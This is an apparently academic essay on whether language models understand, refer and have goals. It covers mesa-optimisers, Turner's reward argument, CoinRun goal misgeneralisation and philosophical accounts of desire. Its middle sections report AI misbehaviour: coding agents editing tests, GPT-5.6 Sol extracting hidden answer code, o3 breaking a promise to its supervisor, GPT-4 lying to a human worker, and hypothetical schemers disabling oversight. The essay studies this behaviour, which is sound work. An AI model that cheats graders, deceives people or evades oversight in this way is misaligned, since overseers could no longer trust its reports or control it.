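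Testing whether an AI model can use a concept in a new case gives evidence about its model of the subject, because using the concept this way is a way of answering a what-if question. The results show that a good definition is weak evidence of that ability, at least in the models tested, which newer ones have since replaced. It is harder to justify concluding that the models didn't understand the concepts at all. That argument assumes that people who can define a concept can nearly always use it, but some students can't. For example, a student who can define a sonnet may still write one with too many syllables in a line.

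A model can also fail to apply a concept because something else gets in the way, so, as Millière and Buckner point out, a failure doesn't necessarily show a lack of competence. For example, language models process text as tokens, so they have to learn how words sound indirectly, which makes rhyming harder. Beger and colleagues found that when o3 saw the ConceptARC grids as images and could use code, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. It often got even the size of the grid wrong, so poor vision is a more likely explanation than a poor understanding of the rule.

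A fairer test would ask people and current models to define the same concepts and apply them to the same problems, including some that require no rhyming, counting or vision. If models still failed on problems that people who gave equally good definitions solved, the case for Potemkin understanding would be much stronger.

### The octopus and the coconut

None of these experiments shows whether a model's words are about anything. A network could continue Othello games perfectly even if nobody had ever made an Othello board. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the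 cable and replies in place of one of the speakers. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The octopus receives only the form of the messages, meaning the signals and the patterns they make.
2. To know what a word means, one must be able to connect it to something outside language, such as coconuts.
3. The form of the messages doesn't provide this connection.
4. A language model trained only on text is in the same position as the octopus.
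5. Therefore neither of them knows what its words mean, however well it imitates people who do.

Bender and Koller add that the imitation would eventually fail. If the remaining speaker were attacked by a bear and asked how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus would have no useful advice. Current models can give such advice because their training text is much larger than two people's messages and includes a lot about bears. But the main argument doesn't depend on this prediction, since its conclusion is meant to hold even for a perfect imitation.

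One can resist the argument by denying that meaning always requires a connection to things. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. For example, "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists. Text contains plenty of evidence about these roles, so a model could learn them. On this view, relational understanding includes much of what it takes to know a meaning. But if meaning depends on the whole network of concepts, a change to any part of the network could change every meaning. It is also unclear whether the statistical patterns a model learns amount to the right kind of role.

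Another reply is that words must connect to the world, but not every speaker has to make the connection personally. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, a name refers to a person because someone once gave that person the name and others passed it on. Someone who has only read a headline about Levent Alpöge can therefore refer to him by name. On externalist views like this one, what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

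In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch applies this to language models. He argues that many of their words refer to the same things as ours because the models inherit reference from their training text. He makes this case for names and for a wider class of words he calls paradigm terms, assuming for the sake of argument that models have no mental states. On his view, the octopus argument is not a good test of reference, since a word can refer to coconuts even if its user has never encountered one.

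The best argument that a model's outputs are meaningless starts from an example that Koch himself uses. If a random letter generator happens to produce "Kripke was a philosopher", the output isn't about Kripke. Something must distinguish a person's use of the sentence from this accident, and intention is an obvious candidate. Kripke required that someone who picks up a name intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they got it from. If models have no intentions, they can't meet this requirement, and the chain of uses that links the name to its bearer breaks when the name reaches them. Their outputs would then look like language, but readers would supply the meaning.

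Koch replies that the design of a language model serves the same function as this intention. Training makes the model reproduce the way people use a name, so its use stays connected to theirs. The letter generator lacks this connection, since its output would be the same if nobody had ever written about Kripke. The connection is enough if reference requires only a reliable link to earlier uses, but not if it requires an intention. Millière and Buckner report that some philosophers have dropped the requirement of intention, partly because people can refer to things involuntarily.

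Models can also introduce new names, for example for parts of a picture they have made out of text characters. These names have no earlier use from which to inherit a meaning. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who otherwise treat models' outputs as borrowing their meaning from human text, respond that a model can be said to have beliefs and intentions if these best explain what it does. What it takes for a system to have such states is a separate dispute.

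Koch's argument, if it works, defeats the claim that the outputs are meaningless, but it doesn't show that the model understands them. The octopus's word "coconut" could refer to coconuts even if the octopus has no idea what a coconut is. Koch notes that Bender and Koller don't distinguish meaning from reference, and much of the disagreement depends on this distinction. Bender and Koller's conclusion is more plausible as a claim about what the octopus knows than as a claim about what its words refer to.

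The comparison between a language model and the octopus can also be challenged. Millière and Buckner explain that a representation must be capable of being wrong. A state in a frog's brain that responds to both flies and bees is wrong about the bees only if its function is to detect flies. Training a network to predict the next token seems to give its states functions that concern only text. But Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that later training on human preferences can change this, because it favours states that help the model give factually accurate answers. Those states would then have the function of representing the world, even if the model never received anything but text. This argument depends largely on how far raters rewarded answers for being true rather than just sounding true.

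Unlike the octopus, an agent that creates a file, names it and later opens it by that name has a connection to the file that doesn't depend on anyone else's text. If it uses the wrong name, the command fails, and it can correct the mistake. It can therefore check its words against the things they stand for, at least for files and programs. It can't similarly check what it writes about coconuts unless it has a camera or a robot arm.

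## Being trained on an objective and having it as a goal

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can give a network's internal states a function, such as representing the world accurately. A stronger and very tempting claim is that training gives the whole network a goal, namely its training objective. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Training selected the language model for achieving a low loss.
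2. If a process selects something for producing a result, that thing pursues the result.
3. Therefore, the language model pursues a low loss.

The second premise is weak, but the first is roughly true. Pretraining keeps changing the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, rather than picking the best of many finished networks, but the final weights are still there because they helped with prediction. The same is true of reinforcement learning, with high reward in place of low loss.

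### Bottle caps, people and lookup tables

Engineers who design bottle caps keep the designs that hold water in and drop the ones that leak, but a finished cap doesn't pursue anything. If the bottle cracks lower down, the cap stays where it is and the water runs out. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the bottle cap to distinguish what people have optimised a system for from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. A definition of "pursue" broad enough to cover bottle caps would make the conclusion about language models uninteresting.

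Natural selection favoured genes that led to more copies of themselves, yet hardly anyone tries to maximise copies of their genes, and many people decide not to have children. People pursue food, sex and company, which usually went along with having more descendants in the environments where our ancestors lived. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, and it has weaknesses. Evolution shapes a brain indirectly, through genes, while training sets every weight in a network directly. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that people are born with very few targets and learn most of them from feedback during their lives. The case still works as a counterexample, because if the second premise were true without exception, people would pursue genetic fitness.

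A language model is more like a lookup table with a row for every text up to some length and, in each row, a probability for every possible next token. Training could adjust these probabilities to lower the loss. In the row for "she drank a cup of", the entries for "tea" and "coffee" would settle at the frequencies with which those words follow the phrase in the training text. A program that uses the table finds the row for the given text and reads out the probabilities, without comparing options or using the loss.

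The lookup table shows that a low loss on the training text isn't enough to give a system the goal of a low loss, since the table does as well on that text as any network could and has no such goal. It doesn't show that real language models lack goals, because they, unlike the table, can sensibly continue texts they have never seen.

Proponents of the selection argument can still say that selection makes a system likely to pursue what it was selected for, at least if the system is complex enough to pursue anything. The bottle cap and the table are not counterexamples to this version, but it needs an account of how training would put a goal into a network.

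### What a learned optimiser would be

Hubinger and colleagues describe one way it could happen. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an explicitly represented objective. The algorithm that trains a network is an optimiser, since it searches through possible weights for ones with a low loss. A chess program that tries out moves and picks the one leading to the best position is also an optimiser. If training produces a network that works this way too, they call it a learned optimiser, or "mesa-optimiser".

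A low loss can't show that a network is an optimiser, because that depends on the network's internal structure, and very different structures can produce the same outputs. For example, a table could store every answer that a search would give to a finite list of questions. To find a learned optimiser, researchers would have to look inside the network for options and for something that scores them, then check that changing the scores changes the choice. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented rhyme words in advance, which is some evidence of options inside a language model, but not of an objective like low loss.

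Hubinger and colleagues also ask when training would favour a network that searches. Suppose there are N kinds of task, each needing a completely different strategy. Training has a total amount of optimisation P to spend, measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of strategies still under consideration. It can spend these bits on tuning the network for particular tasks, or on building an ability to search. If an ability to contribute x bits of search to any task costs f(x) bits of training, then each task gets

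(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. Say that each bit of search costs 10 bits of training. With 5 kinds of task, adding a bit of search takes 2 bits of tuning away from each task and gives back 1, so training does better to spend everything on ready-made habits. With 100 kinds of task, it takes away only 0.1 and gives back 1, so search is much better.

Language models receive an enormous variety of requests, which favours search according to this model. But Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model, and its assumption that different requests need completely different strategies is badly wrong for text. The same grammar and facts help with almost all requests.

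Search can also be a compact way of storing a complicated strategy. For a long enough maze, a list of every turn takes up more space than a general method for finding a path, so a training process that favours simple networks might produce a general maze-solver even if it used only one maze. But search takes many steps, and a single pass through a language model allows a limited number. Hubinger and colleagues expected learned search to be more likely in models that can save intermediate results. Recent models can do this by writing out their reasoning.

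A network that searches may not be searching for what its training rewarded. In an example from the same paper, an agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent whose internal objective is to reach red things earns as much reward as one whose objective is to reach doors. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, however, the first agent goes to the furniture and the second goes to a door. The selection argument therefore requires evidence both that the network searches and that it searches for what training rewarded, and a low loss doesn't establish either.

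### Predicting a coin and steering it

Whether a system could gain anything by changing the world depends on how developers score it. Suppose the training text is a very long record of flips of a fair coin, too long to memorise. If the network always gives heads a probability of p, its average loss is

−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p).

When a network predicts the flips of a fair coin, its average loss is lowest, at 0.69 nats, if it gives heads a probability of 0.5. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 1.20 nats. The network can't reduce this loss by influencing the coin, because the flips have already happened.

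Pretraining works the same way. The training text is fixed, and the network receives the true earlier tokens regardless of what it predicted, so it can't lower its loss by steering the text towards something easy to predict, such as the same word repeated forever. Its loss also doesn't depend on any effects it has on readers, markets or elections.

Now suppose developers train an agent to forecast coin flips that haven't happened yet. After each flip, the reward is ln p, where p is the probability the agent gave to the side that came up. If the agent can only watch, its best forecast is still 0.5, and its average reward is −0.69. But if it has tools that let it replace the coin with one that lands heads 99% of the time, it can forecast heads at 0.99 and get an average reward of −0.06. Both forecasts match the coin's actual probability of heads. The developers wanted good predictions, but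 their reward also favors making the coin more predictable.

A forecast can change the outcome even if the model has no tools. If the person with the coin reads the forecast and lays down whichever side it favours, a confident forecast of either heads or tails will come true. Similarly, a widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) mentions self-fulfilling prophecies as an undesirable means by which a learned optimiser could pursue even the correct objective. Training on rewards that arrive after the event would favour such forecasts for their effects, whereas training only on old records would not, though a model trained that way might still make one.

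This makes the selection argument more worrying for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, because reinforcement learning does favour outputs for their effects. But developers can only reward what they can measure. When people rate the answers, training favours answers that make raters approve, and when a program runs tests, training favours whatever makes the program report a pass.

### Why Turner thinks reward isn't the target

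Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning generally doesn't produce systems that aim at reward. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without the reward.

Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that the button causes its rewards, but by then training has strengthened many computations that deal with rubbish and none that aim at the button. The robot would even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and the rubbish would stay on the floor. Turner thinks people avoid a life of artificially stimulating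 their brain's reward system for much the same reason.

Turner also disputes the selection argument. The robot got a reward exactly when rubbish went into the bin, so selecting for reward was equally selecting for putting rubbish into bins, and nothing about selection itself favours the first description over the second. Some learning algorithms provably end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but he points out that the proofs rest on conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every possible action at least once, which would soon destroy a real agent.

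The argument's scope depends on the learning algorithm. Turner was mainly discussing algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without planning. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that gwern, a writer on AI, disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The clearest case is a program that predicts how much reward each plan would bring and carries out the one it predicts will bring the most. Such a program clearly seems to aim at reward, or at least at its own estimate of it. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, but doubts that practical systems are much like it.

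A more serious problem is that a language model learns about graders, test scores and AI systems that cheat from its training text, before reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore produce thoughts like "the grader will probably check this" from the start of reinforcement learning, and training will strengthen such thoughts if they lead to higher scores. In a follow-up, Turner concedes that he missed this in 2022 and now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it.

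The variety of training tasks also matters. Working out what the grader rewards can help a model both write a sonnet and solve a maze, while knowing how to write a sonnet doesn't help with the maze. A model trained on many kinds of task therefore gets more practice at working out what the grader rewards. Turner raised this point himself in 2022 and replied that training equally favours simply doing the rewarded activities.

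In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which makes it easier to compare the possibilities. On this model, a motive is more likely to survive training if it leads to behaviour that causes the training to keep it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, describes three kinds of AI that would do well:

- Fitness-seekers aim at reward itself, or at being the version that ends up in use.
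- Schemers have some other long-term aim, and earn a high reward because that is how they get into a position to pursue it.
- Kludges have a patchwork of aims that happened to pay off in training, such as passing tests and flattering users.

All three could behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. A schemer might disable its oversight once it could get away with it, while a kludge would probably keep flattering people. Turner's robot is most like a kludge with a single aim. The model therefore supports his reasoning that high reward in training doesn't show that a system aims at reward, though high reward doesn't rule this out either. How likely each motive is depends on factors the model doesn't specify, such as which one a network learns most easily. The post adds that the model omits the effect of AIs reflecting on their own motives, which might matter most.

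### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues used a simple video game, CoinRun, to show that a system can learn to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but used them to reach the wrong place.

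The reward had no loophole, since the agent earned it only by reaching the coin. In the training levels, though, "go to the coin" and "go right" led to the same place, and the agent apparently learned the easier rule. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reproduced the failure and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

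An agent can also learn to pursue a means as if it were an end. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, only opening chests earned a reward, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it could use only half of them.

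It's harder to say exactly what the CoinRun agent had learned, because its two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor chose the moves, and the critic estimated the reward to come. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no clear difference to them. If the actor had also been aiming for the wall, the agent would have stopped there when the experimenters made the wall passable. Instead, it ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

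*CoinRun* (2023) raises a further doubt by comparing the trained agent with a baseline that chose at random among three ways of moving right. The trained agent did only 3.63% better, and that advantage may have come from learning to avoid monsters and lava. The agent may have had a habit of going right without representing the end of the level as a goal. Langosco and colleagues don't claim to have found a learned optimiser. Their result shows that training on an objective doesn't guarantee that a system will pursue it, but it provides little evidence about how often language models go wrong in this way, since the experimenters deliberately placed the coin at the right-hand wall.

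### High scores without the task

The CoinRun agent scored badly on the measure it was trained on when the coin was in a different place. In reward hacking, by contrast, a system scores well on the measure without doing the task it is meant to measure. A coding agent might edit the tests so that they pass, or write a program that contains only the expected answers.

Reward hacking is hard to count because someone has to decide whether each odd solution is a cheat. ImpossibleBench, which Zhong and colleagues created in 2025, avoids this problem. As *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes it, the tests in each coding task contradict the written instructions, so an agent that follows the instructions gets a low score. Passing every test requires breaking a rule, so a perfect score proves that the agent cheated.

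*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text games where a program can detect the use of loopholes. Most of the models cheated more as the games got harder and honest play became less likely to work, which suggests that they were not simply confused about the rules. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced cheating but didn't stop it. When the models kept a memory between games, those that had cheated once tended to cheat again.

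Reinforcement learning seems to make the problem worse in at least one case. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. The survey warns against treating such figures as a general rate, because they come from one model family and one set of tasks, and "reward hacking" covers several behaviours. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted simple grid games for language models and found that reinforcement learning didn't correct the failures. This would be expected if the reward is flawed, since more training would strengthen whatever behaviour earns it.

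An evaluation by the research organisation METR shows that a model can score well on a task without doing it as intended. To measure how long a task a model can handle, METR gives it over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

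METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to over 270 hours, and excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours).

The three calculations differed only in how they scored the same model behaviour. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust, and it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how much a model cheats.

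### What the cheating is for

A model that cheats on a test might be aiming at the score, at looking successful, or at completing the task as it understands it. It might also have no further aim and just be using a few tricks that worked in training. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the motive they reconstructed was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

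It takes an experiment to separate these motives, because a model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to help its user behave alike whenever the grader rewards helping the user. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automated grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. In the other's, the preferences were the other way round. The documents described only what each party liked, so the models couldn't simply imitate AI systems in them. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

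gap = (how often the first copy used single quotes) − (how often the second copy did).

The gap is about zero if a model ignores both parties, positive if it follows the grader, and negative if it follows users. The documents had to set the grader's taste against the users', because if they had mentioned only the grader's, a helpful model might have assumed that users shared it. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise that as a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

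To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained models to please a particular party, then tried to identify that party from the gaps. This mostly worked, but a model trained to please users still favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Over the run, the models' choices of coding style increasingly followed the grader's preferences when these conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership. Their choices changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

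Another test of honesty made a coding agent promise its supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed the two preferences, it did so 9% of the time. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on whether it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

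Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks and that had learned to edit the tests. In one comparison of coding styles, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same kind of training raised the gap in Kimi K2.5 from 2 points to 15. This suggests a general tendency to do what the grader rewards, at least in gpt-oss-120b. Learning a few specific tricks, such as how to edit a test file, would not easily explain a change in coding style.

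The evidence is limited because the rise during training comes from a single run of a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and most of the tasks were short. The extra training on invented documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways, although this wouldn't easily explain why the late version of o3 reacted so differently from the early one.

Some evidence also comes from inside networks. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represents training tasks that are easy to exploit differently from those that aren't, and that the difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. So the representation affected behaviour, but it need not have been a goal. A student who thinks about what the examiner wants may care about the examiner's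 approval, or may only be using the examiner's wishes as a clue to what the question means.

None of this settles whether Turner was right. He says his thesis concerned only systems that value the reward signal for its own sake, and that nearly all the behaviour people have observed is instead specification gaming, his term for finding unintended solutions that score well. His best evidence is a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained Claude in steps that might have led it to tamper with its own reward function. It did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner acknowledges that a system could optimise reward without tampering with anything, and that nobody has good data on this.

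Turner has also said that he would be proved wrong if a system trained with only standard reinforcement learning chose reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. The promise experiment doesn't meet this standard, because breaking the promise also completed the coding task. Requiring the system to try to influence the reward signal is stricter than his 2022 definition, which required only a preference for reward over the task. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, a user asks for an odd number, other text in the prompt reveals a grader that rewards even numbers, and a late version of o3 decides to satisfy the grader. That choice fits the 2022 definition, although the model didn't tamper with the reward. The researchers picked this transcript as a striking example,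 so it doesn't show how often the model would make the same choice. Repeating this choice across many kinds of task would directly test Turner's original claim.

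## When a system counts as having a goal

When a late version of o3 chose to satisfy the grader instead of the user, it may have had reward as a goal, or training may only have made it likely to write that kind of text. More experiments on o3 won't settle which explanation is right unless people agree on what having a goal requires. Philosophers have offered three main accounts, based on how one can predict a system, how it tends to behave, and what is inside it.

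### Three accounts and three machines

On Daniel Dennett's account, a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it reliably predicts what it does. One can predict a machine's behavior from the physics of its parts, from the job its designers built it to do, or from the beliefs and goals that a rational agent in its position would have. Dennett calls the last approach the intentional stance.

The rule "the switch closes below 20 degrees" correctly predicts that a thermostat will turn on the heating when the room is at 18 degrees. Saying that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that it is 18 gives the same prediction, so talk of wanting adds nothing. With a strong chess program, nobody can work out the next move by reading the code, but someone who assumes that the program wants to win and looks for the best move will often be right.

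Assuming a goal helps predict some of what language models do, but not all of it. The frequencies of "tea" and "coffee" predict how a base model will complete "she drank a cup of" better than any goal does. But if we assume that a coding agent wants its tests to pass, we can predict that when they fail it will read the error message, change the code and run them again. Predictions can also show that we have attributed the wrong goal. Wanting working code and wanting a high score would lead to the same behaviour until the agent finds a way to cheat. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, its behaviour fit the goal of a high score better than the goal of working code.

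The dispositional account is about how a system would behave, whether or not anyone finds that behavior useful to predict. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, on which to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The condition about beliefs allows for mistakes, as when someone who wants water drinks poison, thinking it is water.

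A thermostat has a disposition of this kind, since it keeps the heating on for longer if someone opens a window. But it can only control the heating and can't close the window, so anyone who thinks a goal requires flexibility will deny that it has one. A chess program can find a new way to win after almost any reply, but its flexibility is limited to moves in the game, and it does nothing to stop an opponent from switching off the computer. To judge how flexible a language model is, one would have to know how it behaves under many different prompts.

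Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended the representational account, on which a goal requires an internal state that stands for the outcome and helps to guide behaviour towards it. The setting on a thermostat's dial arguably does both, so a representationalist who wants to exclude thermostats has to add a condition, such as that the state can combine with others in reasoning. A chess program contains code that detects checkmate, and its search uses this code to choose moves.

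The accounts differ on one of Dennett's examples, a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early although nothing in its code represents that aim. Attributing the aim to the program predicts its moves, which is enough for Dennett to count it as a goal, but a representationalist would also require the program to represent it. The CoinRun agent may be a similar case, since it reliably ran to the right but may not have represented the end of the level as a goal.

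Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier to settle under the representational account, because researchers can inspect every number inside a network. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for matching internal states to beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile for this, and that behaviour has to come first. They are right at least that researchers can't tell what a pattern of activity represents just by inspecting it. A pattern that gets stronger as an agent approaches its target could represent the target, the distance to it, or the expectation that the task is nearly over. To find out which, researchers would have to change the pattern and see whether the agent heads somewhere else. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions of this kind to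 distinguish systems that store a goal from those that only appear to have one.

### Are models stable enough to have goals?

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, but that beliefs and desires also require robust dispositions to act. Their test for a goal is whether a model's outputs are stable enough that promoting the goal is the best explanation of them. They don't think producing mostly text rules this out, because a person who could act only by typing would still want things.

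Some evidence comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a second accepts or refuses. If the second refuses, neither gets anything. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues in which an early version of ChatGPT offered more as the proposer if it had already played the other role. This looks like a player adjusting its plan, but a model that imitates people might make the same adjustment if people do.

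Coding agents are better evidence, because they divide a task into sub-goals, follow a written plan and revise it when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. The user sets the agent's goal, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour comes from several sources, including pretraining, later training and the instructions in the prompt, with no clear order of priority among them.

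The user's role in setting the goal seems the least important of these, since an employee can adopt a goal that a manager sets. The lack of memory limits how long a goal lasts, but the agent can still have one during the session. The mixture of sources is more serious, because an agent pushed toward different outcomes may have no single goal even within one task.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to attributing goals to a model. Murray Shanahan and others have noted that a slight change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently. Suppose an agent books the cheapest flight when the user writes "find me a flight" and the most comfortable one when the user writes "get me a flight". Neither a goal of saving money nor a goal of comfort explains both bookings.

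One possible reply is that every conversation creates a different agent, so the agent playing chess today can have the goal of winning even if the agent writing a poem tomorrow does not. This reply allows for short-lived goals, but each agent must still be stable within its own conversation. The experiments on goal drift suggest that this stability is limited, though people get sidetracked too, so this is probably a matter of degree.

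Another reply is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different outputs. What the model says would then often differ from what it believes. Almost any answer could count as an attempt to please, so the hypothesis has to predict something specific to be testable. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 increasingly followed the grader over users. This counts against pleasing the user as its underlying goal, but it shows that one hidden factor can explain choices that otherwise look unrelated.

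### From answering questions to having goals

Goldstein and Levinstein take theories of desire and check whether models satisfy them. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that this is the wrong place to start, because every such theory is more doubtful than the fact that ChatGPT answers questions. Someone who asks it for the capital of France gets the right answer. The part of their argument that concerns goals runs as follows:

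1. ChatGPT answers questions.
2. Anything that answers questions performs actions.
3. Anything that performs actions has intentions.
4. Anything that has intentions has the goal of carrying them out.
5. Therefore, ChatGPT has goals.

Cappelen and Dever treat premises 2 to 4 as reasonable inferences that strong contrary evidence could overturn, not as truths by definition. This makes the premises easier to accept but weakens the conclusion. If each of the three inferences is 90% reliable, the reliability of the whole chain from answers to goals could be as low as about 73%. They would reply that evidence for one part also supports the others, as when signs of planning strengthen the case for intentions.

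They also reject the reply that ChatGPT is "just autocomplete", comparing it to a hundred-dollar bill, which is dyed fibre but not only that. Millière and Buckner make much the same point about the redescription fallacy.

The word "answers" is the weak point of the argument. A calculator can answer "What is 7 × 8?" without having intentions, so premise 2 is false if "answers" is meant in that thin sense. If answering means performing a speech act, an action done with words, then the sceptic denies premise 1. Cappelen and Dever respond that hundreds of millions of users, over billions of exchanges, have found that ChatGPT understands and answers them, and that this outweighs any theory. The exchanges do show that ChatGPT, unlike a calculator, can respond sensibly to a huge range of questions. But few users were checking whether an intention lay behind the answers, so their agreement is weak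 evidence that one did.

Cappelen and Dever also explain how a model could acquire aims. A heart's aim of pumping blood comes from natural selection, and a juicer's comes from its designer. They propose training as another source, because it keeps weights that score well and changes those that don't. They argue that ChatGPT aims at truth partly because most people who wrote its training text were trying to say something true.

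But a heart aims to pump blood only in the sense that pumping blood is its function, and a thing can have a function without pursuing anything, as the bottle cap does. Pretraining also rewards correctly predicting a false sentence as much as correctly predicting a true one. If pretraining gives the model a function, that function is more likely to be predicting what people write than telling the truth.

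Some philosophers use the same links in reverse to argue that a statistical text generator doesn't speak, however good its text is. On their view, speaking is a kind of action, actions require intentions, and a text generator has none. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses the related view that models are cultural technologies, like printing presses, that pass on what people have written.

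Those who deny that language models act rely largely on the difference between an error and a deliberate wrong. A clerk can write the wrong number by misreading it or on purpose, but a printing press can only make errors. On their view, a language model can also only make errors, because a false output is simply a bad prediction.

Models may already tell falsehoods in pursuit of a goal. In a test where GPT-4 needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, it told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The falsehood served the task and followed from the model's written reasoning, unlike an accidental error such as a misprint. One can reply that GPT-4 was only pursuing a goal that the testers had given it, but this objection works only if a real goal must be the system's own.

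Philosophers who follow Kant can defend this premise by pointing to living things. Even a single cell keeps itself going without anyone having assigned it the task, whereas a machine's purpose comes from outside. On this view, thermostats, chess programs and language models don't have goals. But the view ties goals to survival more closely than people usually do. Someone who dies saving a child had a goal that did nothing for her own survival. Perhaps only beings that maintain themselves can have goals of any kind, but that claim needs a separate argument.

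### Looking for intentions inside the network

The philosopher Iwan Williams takes a middle position, which he explains in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams: Do Language Models Have Intentions?* He starts from the difference between intentions and other states of mind. Believing that there is beer in the fridge is a way of describing the world, while intending to put some there leads to changing it. Intentions also differ from desires. A person can want both to eat a cake and to lose weight, but someone who intends to eat the cake has made a choice. Williams lists five features that philosophers associate with intentions:

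- Directive function: an intention moves its owner to bring something about.
- Distance in time: it can concern the next second or a retirement decades away.
- Abstraction: it can be as exact as a dance step or as vague as getting a well-paid job.
- Commitment: it settles a choice and stays in place unless there is a reason to reconsider.
- Planning: it calls for further intentions about the means, and rules out others that conflict with it.

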